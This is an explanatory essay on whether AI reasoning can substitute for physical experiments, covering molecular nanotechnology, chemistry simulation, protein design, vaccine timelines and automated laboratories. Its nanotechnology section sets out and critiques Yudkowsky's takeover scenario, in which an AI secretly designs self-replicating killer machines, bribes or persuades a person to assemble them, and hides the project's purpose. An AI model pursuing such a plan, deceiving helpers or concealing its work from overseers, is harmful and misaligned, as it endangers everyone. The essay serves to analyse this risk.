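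Mistakes in ultrasound also show at once. If tilting the probe lowers the score, the operator can tilt it back, and can try dozens of such adjustments in a few minutes. In the laboratory, a mistake made on Monday may not show until Thursday, when the beginner no longer knows which step caused it. A better adviser could prevent some mistakes and recognise others sooner, but the beginner would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

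Instant feedback does not teach every skill quickly. A violin pupil whose teacher hears each wrong note immediately still needs years of practice. Much of an ultrasound expert's skill lies in recognising a good picture, and the software does that for the operator. The remaining movements are small and safe to repeat, but they still take some practice. In the rural study, the odds of a diagnostic scan were nearly three times higher from an operator's eleventh scan onwards than in the first ten.

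AI instruction should work best when the hard part is knowing what to do, as in replacing a part in an unfamiliar machine. It should help less with plastering a wall or welding a pipe, where a beginner can understand the instructions perfectly and still be unable to carry them out. Many trades involve both kinds of work, so AI might shorten an apprenticeship without replacing it.

Here too, the problem is easier for a single employer than for a whole economy. Nine of the 153 people in the laboratory trial completed the core sequence without a teacher, and an employer who needed only one technician could hire one of those nine. Turning millions of office workers into electricians would take instruction that works for ordinary people, and the factor of 2 for better workers depends on such instruction.

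All of these tasks had a known correct procedure, which the AI could look up or copy from an expert. Someone building a machine that nobody has built before has no such procedure to follow, however well the instructor explains.

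## Molecular machines: can a design be right without experiments?

Yudkowsky's best-known account of how an AI could kill everyone depends on a machine that nobody has built. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI designs self-replicating, bacteria-like machines and orders the first parts from companies that make biological molecules. It bribes or persuades someone to mix the parts, which form a tiny factory that builds the rest. The finished machines multiply using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to find a better method.

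The scenario combines several claims:

1. Existing data already contain most of what the designer needs, although people have not extracted it.
2. Physics allows self-replicating machines that outperform living cells.
3. An AI can calculate a design that works within the first few attempts.
4. Suppliers can make the first parts, and someone who does not understand the project will put them together.
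5. The first machines can build others from stronger materials, again with little testing.

Finding the helper looks like the easiest part of the plan, since AI agents already hire strangers for short errands. But if a mixture did nothing, an untrained helper could not tell the AI why, so the plan relies heavily on the design being right.

### How much existing data can reveal

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues for the first claim. In a world where people as smart as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which encode a picture from another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third, people have worked out much of that universe's physics. Its inhabitants think much more slowly than humans and are running the human world as a simulation.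 The humans escape by persuading one of them to mix the contents of some vials, which takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

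Information theory leaves a lot of room for better thinking. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could pick one possibility out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky acknowledges that repetitive data contain less information than their length suggests, and that a bit is useless for learning about anything unrelated to it.

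Those exceptions matter a great deal in practice, according to the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, titotal points out that the two-thousandth frame of a video of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The video also can't show that apples attract each other. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on the apples several billion times harder than they pull on each other. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

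As titotal admits, a real AI wouldn't have to work from a few pictures. It could read every physics textbook, and the people in Yudkowsky's story also get to read the aliens' scientific papers. Designing a molecular machine without new experiments depends on whether anyone has already made the relevant measurements, and some of them will be missing for a machine unlike any that exists.

### What living cells prove

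Algae show that self-replicating molecular machines can exist. An alga is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, runs on sunlight and can copy itself in less than a day. Its ribosomes build proteins according to genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares add in their online supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that proteins can build other materials, such as bone.

They expect a good designer to do better than biology, because natural selection cannot plan. The nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. That route was short in fish, and evolution could only lengthen it. Selection also rarely produces improvements that need several changes at once. If a feature requires five genes and each occurs in 10% of animals, only one animal in 100,000 has all five.

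An engineer could also use stronger materials than proteins. Many of the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution favoured weakly held structures because random changes to them are more likely to produce something useful. An engineer would not have to rely on random changes.

This is a good argument that better machines are possible, but it doesn't show how many attempts they would take. Evolution needed billions of years of trial and error to produce algae. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that every book ever written could fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. The storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is larger than that cube and holds about a fifty-seventh as much. Feynman was right that enormous miniaturisation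 was possible, but getting this far has taken the industry more than sixty years.

### Drexler's factories and Smalley's fingers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines long before anyone linked them to AI takeover. His first paper on the subject, in 1981, compared proteins to motors, cables, pumps and conveyor belts, according to *Nanotechnology's spring* in Works in Progress. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers" that would build things molecule by molecule, and *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out the physics of a desktop factory.

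In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler's factory would instead hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places, a method called mechanosynthesis. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the idea, reports that Drexler proposed positioning molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, more than a million times a second. He told its researchers that he was not proposing a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

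*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, who concluded in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". He called his two objections "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, and fingers made of atoms would be too thick for enough of them to fit. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

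*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented four letters between the two men in a chemists' magazine. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms need no separate control because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without fingers.

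Smalley wrote that if the machine used enzymes, it would need water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes, and that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley countered that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reliable reactions to be very short.

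Drexler had the stronger argument about water. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without it, as he pointed out, although not by positioning individual molecules. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a 2004 letter in which he says some scientists agreed with Smalley's conclusions, but none would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

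Smalley's point about unwanted reactions is harder to answer. Drexler proposed trying different molecules, positions or products, but somebody has to find out which combinations work, and neither man had measured how many there were to try.

Even if Drexler was right, that would not be enough for Yudkowsky's scenario. Drexler described factories with computers and conveyors, not roaming, self-copying robots. He also expected that reaching these factories would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages, each using the tools from the one before.

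### The attempt to build with diamond

In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration began trying to turn Drexler's idea into a working machine, and it planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It preferred to build with diamond and diamondoids, which are small, stiff cages of carbon and hydrogen. titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) describes what happened.

Most of the work was theoretical. One study simulated a single step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. At this scale, a tool can hold atoms only by forming a chemical bond with them. titotal compares the process to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, then ripping the hand away and hoping the brick stays.

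The simulation showed why this is difficult. Once the carbon pair had bonded to both the tool and the surface, detaching it from the tool took about 5 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms), while detaching it from the surface took only about 3. A tool tipped with germanium atoms failed to leave the carbon behind in four of five simulated attempts, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two tools that touched would also fuse together. In a later and more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal finds that result hard to believe, and only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

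The collaboration's one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began trying to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond in 2008. To see whether the carbon had landed, the team needed an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with an extremely sharp tip. After ten months it had a few blurred images of diamond. Whenever the tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. They switched to silicon, where they operated an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force, but nobody in the collaboration ever placed a carbon pair on diamond.

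Better thinking might have saved some of that time. In 2004, before he joined the project, Moriarty warned that even this simplest reaction was "practically near-impossible". But he based that warning on long experience with such microscopes, including many experiments that failed because a molecule stuck to the tip.

The failure also concerned only one material. titotal, who admits to guessing, thinks it more than 95% likely that some material allows a self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria, but gives the diamond version a 10% chance at most. A commenter on the essay, who also admits to guessing, gives a 50% chance to a very powerful nanofactory of some kind and 5% to a diamond-based one.

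Giving up diamond has a drawback, as another commenter under the essay observes. Drexler's designs look calculable because their stiff parts are meant to move predictably. Machines made of softer material would behave more like cells, with parts that drift, steps that sometimes fail, and a need for constant repair. Designing such a machine from theory might be no easier than designing a diamond one.

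### Why chemistry is hard to calculate

The equation that governs electrons in molecules has been known since 1926, so in principle a computer could predict any molecular machine's behaviour. The difficulty is the size of the calculation. On a grid with ten points along each of the three dimensions, the state of one electron is a set of 1,000 numbers, one for each point. Because electrons repel each other, where one is likely to be depends on where the others are, so two electrons need a number for every pair of positions, or a million in all. With K points per dimension and N electrons, the total is K^(3N).

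A unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Describing their combined quantum state on a grid with ten points per dimension takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a million times as much computer memory would make room for only two more electrons. Some methods can avoid storing all these numbers, but no known method gives exact answers for large molecules in general.

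Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the full state with the density of electrons at each point, so the number of values no longer grows exponentially with the number of electrons. But physicists then have to approximate how electrons affect each other. The simplest version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform cloud. A method called GW represents their interactions more accurately but takes longer.

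Suppose LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and GW's with the fourth power. Ignoring other differences between the methods gives these times:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A small protein of 100 amino acids has several thousand electrons. With a million times as much compute, GW could handle only about 32 times as many electrons in the same time.

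Even then, the answers are not exact. One common test is to calculate a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, for instance. LDA often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, a full version of GW was much more accurate but was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

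Errors of that size are tolerable when a researcher wants to narrow a thousand candidate materials to ten and then test those. They are more serious for a machine that has to break one bond and leave its neighbour intact, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes a predicted rate about fiftyfold.

A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, though nobody knows how good they could get. Machine learning already speeds up some of these calculations. But as titotal argues, theory is unlikely to become accurate enough to make experiments unnecessary, and a model that learns from approximate calculations tends to copy their errors. To do better, it needs more exact calculations or measurements.

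### From AlphaFold to designed proteins

Protein folding shows how far a learned model can get without solving the quantum equations. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting that shape from the sequence was a famous unsolved problem. An earlier version of Yudkowsky's scenario, quoted in a reader's comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, begins with a superintelligence solving this problem. In *AGI Ruin*, he recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized computers.

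Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, with ordinary computing hardware and no superintelligence. The critics had underestimated what a computer could learn from patterns. But AlphaFold learned those patterns from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It reduced the need for new experiments by making better use of this existing data, and no comparable archive exists for molecular machines made of new materials.

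Researchers then used learned models to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Before that, Cao and colleagues had to test tens of thousands of designs per target in *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (2022), and usually well under 1% bound. Watson and colleagues (2023) used a learned model called RFdiffusion and reported that 19% of their designs bound.

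By 2025 the rates were even higher for some targets. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) reported success rates of 10% to 100% depending on the target, averaging about 46%. Antibodies are harder to design. The company Chai Discovery reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) that 16% of its antibody designs bound, with at most 20 designs tested per target.

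If every design had the average 16% chance of success, 20 designs would produce at least one success for about 97% of targets. Chai Discovery found one for only half of its 52 targets, so some targets were evidently much harder than others, and 20 attempts were not enough to make up for that. An AI that needed one particular protein to work could not count on its being one of the easy ones.

Going from tens of thousands of tests to a few dozen or fewer is still an enormous reduction, and it is the best evidence in this field for Yudkowsky's side. But these results are for proteins that stick to something, which is much simpler than building something. A molecular factory would have to grip its parts, release them at the right moment, get energy and correct its mistakes, and the parts would have to work together.

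Researchers have made progress on proteins that do more than bind. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (Lauko et al., 2025) describes designed enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. titotal describes a molecular arm, built by chemists, that picks up a molecule, moves it and puts it down, although the arm needs changes in acidity to move and cannot build a copy of itself. Drexler is now optimistic about AI's contribution (*AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*). Protein design is also close to the route he proposed in 1981, so the early stages of the scenario are more plausible than the move to diamond-like machines.

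### When thinking can replace a test

*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, an answer written for newcomers to AI safety, argues that theory and experiment can partly substitute for each other. It points out that general relativity was already a good explanation of known physics before experiments specifically confirmed it. A superintelligence could also use simulations where approximate answers are enough, and search all the possible routes to a technology for the one that needs the least testing.

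The last suggestion is the most interesting, because human researchers can rarely compare many routes before choosing one. The Nanofactory Collaboration spent years designing tools for a surface that its experimenters could hardly see. A better planner might have started with silicon or proteins.

Better thinking can also make each test more informative. Suppose only one of a million designs works and the AI has no idea which. Testing one design at a time would take half a million attempts on average. If the AI could devise tests that each ruled out half of the remaining designs, it would need only twenty tests. Learned protein models have similarly reduced the number of tests needed by removing most of the bad candidates before anyone makes them.

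But a test needs an instrument that can detect the difference between good designs and bad ones. Moriarty's team could not have learned much from a failed attempt to place carbon atoms, because it could not see where the atoms had gone. Similarly, general relativity explained a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers knew about only because they had long been measuring the planet's position precisely.

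Some facts are also specific to a particular object. Even with perfect knowledge of physics, no one could work out the band gap of a particular block of silicon without measurements of its impurities, temperature and pressure. In the simulations of the carbon-placing tool, one tool could tear hydrogen atoms off another and become useless. titotal assumes that stray hydrogen in the air would also make a tool useless. If so, the designer would need to know how much was present. An experiment can also fail for a reason that isn't in any textbook, such as, in titotal's example, a colleague contaminating the samples.

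Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the remaining physical tests to hold a superintelligence back much, but even a few hundred tests would require a laboratory, instruments, and people or robots to operate them, rather than one person mixing vials once. The AI would also have to keep the project going without anyone working out its purpose. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked for it. How long they would have depends on how quickly the AI could finish its experiments.

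## A vaccine and automated laboratories: how much experiment time thinking can save

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good case for measuring how much of a project's time goes to design, because its dates are public and the design never changed. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow these instructions to make the spike protein found on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus.

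Chinese scientists published the sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finalised its design two days later, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. The company finished the first batch for human use on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The final trial, with about 30,000 people, began on 27 July. Moderna announced on 16 November that the vaccine worked, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use on 18 December.

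| Interval in 2020 | Days | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | 2 | Design |
| 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Manufacture of the first batch |
| 7 to 24 February | 17 | Testing the batch before release |
| 24 February to 16 March | 21 | Regulation and preparing the first trial |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Early human trials, and preparing the final one |
| 27 July to 16 November | 112 | Recruitment, the wait between doses, and infections accruing |
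| 16 November to 18 December | 32 | More safety data and regulation |

The breakdown by cause is approximate because some of this work overlapped. According to Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, the FDA permitted the second round of trials on 12 May, six days before Moderna announced results from the first. But the overlap hardly affects design's share of the time, which was 2 days out of 342, or 0.6%.

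### What instant design would save

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

Speed-up = 1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose design takes 2% of a project and an AI makes it instantaneous. Then f/s is zero, and the speed-up is 1/0.98, or 1.02. A project of 342 days would finish about a week early. If design took 0.6% of the time, as it actually did for Moderna, the project would finish two days early. The same law applies to the shopping trip that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, where f is two thirds and s is ten.

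People at Moderna and the FDA still had thinking to do after 13 January, such as planning trials, writing applications and analysing data. If this work held up the project for 30% of its length, doing it instantly would make the project 1.43 times as fast and finish the vaccine in about 239 days. For a tenfold speed-up, an AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the time, including most of the time spent on manufacturing and testing.

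The two-day figure also leaves out years of earlier work. A timeline from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shows that researchers already knew how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in the right shape because they had done it for the related disease MERS. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that Moderna had once produced a Zika vaccine in ten months, then its record, and had agreed to a dry run with the NIH before anyone published the new sequence. Much of that earlier work was experimental. With a less familiar kind of virus, both the design and the experiments behind it would have taken longer.

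### Which delays were necessary

Moderna had an effective vaccine in January 2020, as The Week's *Coronavirus* pointed out that December, but nobody could have known in January that it worked. CureVac, a German company, also designed an mRNA vaccine around the spike protein, and it was only 48% effective in its final trial in 2021.

Moderna gave half of the volunteers in its final trial a placebo and waited for people to catch the virus. By the November announcement, 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccinated group. The groups were the same size, so the vaccinated group had about 94% fewer cases.

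More volunteers would have produced those cases sooner. Suppose one in every 1,000 people on placebo falls ill each week. A placebo group of 15,000 has 15 cases a week and reaches 90 in six weeks, while a group of 30,000 reaches 90 in three. An AI with enough money could shorten this part of the trial by hiring more recruiters, nurses and clinics, and by picking cities where infections are about to rise.

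Neither shortens the immune response. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only cases that began at least two weeks after the second dose, so each person needed 42 days. If everything else in the 342 days had taken no time, the work would have gone about eight times faster. A one-dose vaccine would have a lower minimum, but someone would first have to show that one dose was enough.

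In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, so they don't have to wait for natural infections and need far fewer people. But they need a carefully prepared dose of virus and volunteers who accept the risk. British researchers began the first challenge study of the new coronavirus only in March 2021, and it did not test a vaccine. Much of that delay was a choice, because they could have prepared sooner if governments had wanted such trials early on.

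Governments did choose to speed up manufacturing. In April 2020 a US agency promised Moderna up to $483 million, and in May the company arranged for the Swiss manufacturer Lonza to help make up to a billion doses a year, according to Flagship Pioneering. This was manufacturing at risk, which means making a product, or preparing to, before anyone knows whether it works. It doesn't take great intelligence, but it does take a funder willing to lose a few hundred million dollars, since most of the money would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

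The FDA's waiting time was also partly a choice. The agency wanted the typical volunteer to have been monitored for safety for two months after the last dose. A shorter period would have got the vaccine to people sooner but missed more of the side effects that take longer to appear. An AI that didn't care about side effects could skip this step, but it would still have to find out whether its product worked.

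Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. His nine months fit the period from the first human dose to authorisation, since Moderna needed 63 days just to get from a finished design to the first volunteer. Two months from the first dose would leave, beyond the 42 days, less than three weeks for recruitment, exposure to the virus and review. That seems possible only with a challenge trial, or if regulators accepted antibodies in the blood as proof of protection. It would also mean skipping the small early trials that establish a safe dose, or running them alongside the large one.

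### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed, because cells grow and animals age no faster for a clever observer.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits rule out some methods and slow others down.
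- Physical laws set absolute limits.

The vaccine faced several of these limits. The weeks between doses were due to the speed of the body, the wait for 95 cases was due to missing data, and the safety monitoring was due partly to human rules. Amodei expects such limits to loosen over time because an AI could invent new methods, such as replacing an animal experiment with one on cells.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei estimates that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and thinks at ten to a hundred times human speed. He doubts that even such a system could produce a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

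Overall progress can become ten times faster without each project going ten times faster. If one vaccine takes a year, ten teams working in parallel can produce ten vaccines in that year. Amdahl's law limits how soon one project finishes but not how many can run at once. Amodei estimates that a drug could take about a year from start to finish and need a few tries, which would fit comfortably into five or ten years. But ten projects also need about ten times the laboratory space, animals and volunteers, and Amodei says little about where these would come from.

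He focuses on the supply of ideas. By his account, roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have been made earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. He says people had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used this way.

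The history of CRISPR supports Amodei less than he suggests. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria against viruses until 2007. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. So for most of those 25 years biologists lacked this evidence, and better thinking would have helped mainly by getting someone to run the experiment sooner. Repeated success by the same scientist is ambiguous evidence too, because one famous discovery brings more money, equipment and good students for the next. Amodei calls his figures guesses, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in high estimates.

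His argument about clinical trials is stronger, because better ideas would shorten the physical work itself. Many trials are huge because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. An AI that found much better drugs would therefore need fewer patients to test them.

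### What automated laboratories have done

Robots might supply some of the extra experiments. An automated laboratory connects them to software that chooses the next experiment from the results of the last. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

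In 2024 a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified. The A-Lab's researchers defended their demonstration of automated synthesis. The robots did the physical work of mixing and heating, and the dispute was over the analysis, which is thinking.

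A later project is much better documented. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the results in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The goal was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The recipe combines DNA, bacterial extract, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared them on plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

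| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked without earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It received the first results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | People added chemicals it had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It got internet access, software and the paper with the previous record, and people improved the DNA and extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
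| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | People changed how they selected its designs |

The six rounds took six months. The cost of a gram of protein fell from $698, the previous record, to $422, and the yield per litre rose 27%. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held that record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

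It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's thinking. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when people changed several things at once. Smith and colleagues also did not compare GPT-5 with an ordinary search program or a human expert using the same robots.

Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous record recipe. Ginkgo's staff wrote a protocol that had the robots add less of both than that recipe used, in the same amounts for every well. If the yield and the cost of other chemicals had stayed the same, this alone would have cut the cost to about $560 a gram, roughly half of the improvement. But with less extract, the yield might well have fallen if GPT-5 had not found better mixtures. GPT-5 also proposed several of the record recipe's useful ingredients before anyone showed it the paper.

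People still prepared the extract, bought the chemicals, loaded the machines and wrote all the robots' protocols. In the first round, identical mixtures gave very different results, so staff changed several chemical stocks to help the machines dispense them accurately. GPT-5 made few mistakes of its own, with basic design flaws in only two of the 480 plates, including one in which every well contained just glucose and ribose.

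The winning recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' tiny wells, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. The record therefore comes from tests that people did by hand in tubes. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one production system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins and got easily visible amounts of six. The paper had not been peer reviewed by June 2026, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Ginkgo sells the robots that the paper features, as Buntz points out in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (2026).

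Other laboratories have automated longer procedures. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a system in which AI agents plan experiments and run more than 20 kinds of instrument. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the system stored data in DNA and read it back without error, using 11,382 machine operations. People still restock and maintain the machines. This was a demanding test of coordination, but the goal and the equipment were ready in advance.

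### Where the six months went

Most of the mixtures in Boston reacted for 20 hours, so six rounds took about five days of reaction time, or about 3% of the six months. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Scientific American that GPT-5 could analyse the results and propose new experiments in the time a person takes to get coffee and log in. Most of the six months went instead on preparing materials, waiting for machines that other projects were also using, and improving the process. More robots and staff could have shortened most of that.

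Robots can also be slow to set up. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a scientist and an engineer may need weeks to turn an experiment into instructions for a robot called Big Kahuna, according to the laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*. The laboratory built an AI system, AutoLabs, to do this translation. In tests, the robot fully carried out two of five experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. Extra thinking can directly replace this kind of delay because the time goes to two experts trying to understand each other.

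PNNL says that automation lets researchers run five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand. An AI without robots might get a similar increase by hiring five to ten times as many technicians, if it could find enough who worked precisely.

Better thinking can save more time by preventing a failed round of experiments than by planning the round faster. In a 2026 project by Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one, AI systems took three days to produce an idea for a new reaction and a detailed plan, and the whole project took a month. Instant planning would have saved those three days. But UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the first 384 experiments largely failed, because almost all of them contained two incompatible ingredients. Neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed the problem, and chemists found it afterwards with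 the help of one experiment that had worked without the troublesome ingredient. The next series succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, and the last in six of seven. A better chemist, human or AI, might have spotted the problem during planning and saved a round of laboratory work.

### Experiments that robots cannot hurry

The time a series of experiments takes can be written as

T = n × (p + h + w)

where n is the number of rounds that must follow one another, p is planning time per round, h is handling time and w is the time the process itself needs. AI reduces p, and robots or hired technicians reduce h. A better choice of experiments reduces n. To reduce w, researchers have to study a different process or find an earlier sign of the result.

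Suppose a chemist needs ten rounds, each with five days of planning, four of handling and one of reaction. That takes 100 days. If AI and robots cut planning and handling to half a day per round, the project takes 15 days, which is almost seven times faster. But if the experiment is on mice, and each round needs 90 days for a disease to develop instead of one day for a reaction, the same AI and robots only reduce the project from 990 days to 905, a speed-up of 1.09. Also halving the number of rounds would help far more, reducing the total to about 450 days.

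Materials research has some of the shortest waits. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State and Brown universities, makes tiny light-emitting crystals in moving droplets and measures them immediately. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In the 20 hours that a protein mixture takes to react, PoLARIS could run 200 experiments, using each result to choose the next. By contrast, a standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats takes two years. A laboratory with enough rats and staff can test a thousand chemicals at once, but it still has to wait two years for the results.

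When experiments are slow or machines are few, ideas accumulate faster than they can be tested. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that an AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, and that the researchers selected some involving five of those amino acids for testing. A better ranking of the hypotheses would probably have helped them more than a longer list, as is the case for AI researchers who are short of chips.

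The longest waits are in research on ageing, where results may take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker that would quickly show whether a treatment slows ageing, which could shorten the wait to something closer to the length of an ordinary drug trial. But researchers would still have to check that the marker predicts how long treated people live. To do that without a long wait, they would need stored blood samples from people who took similar treatments long ago and whose later health is on record.

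## First attempts in engineering: how often new machines work and how many tries they need

As with laboratory experiments, getting a new machine to work takes at least the number of attempts multiplied by the time each one takes, which can be a year for a rocket. SpaceX first launched its small Falcon 1 rocket in March 2006 and reached orbit on the fourth launch, in September 2008. Reaching orbit on the first launch would have saved those thirty months, and halving the time between launches would have saved fifteen even if it still took four.

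Extra thinking probably reduces the number of tries more than the time each one takes, because people still have to weld the tanks, ship the rocket and fuel it. But a good diagnosis can also shorten the time between tries. SpaceX's second launch came a year after its first, and its third came more than sixteen months after that. The fourth came only eight weeks later, because the next rocket was nearly complete and the repair only required a longer pause between two commands.

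### What counts as a first attempt

A first attempt here means the first time the complete machine has to do its job under real conditions. Firing an engine on a test stand or flying a smaller version doesn't count as a first attempt, but it is still a physical experiment that takes time, equipment and labour. If a rocket reaches orbit on its first launch after a thousand engine tests, its designers avoided failed launches but still ran a thousand physical experiments.

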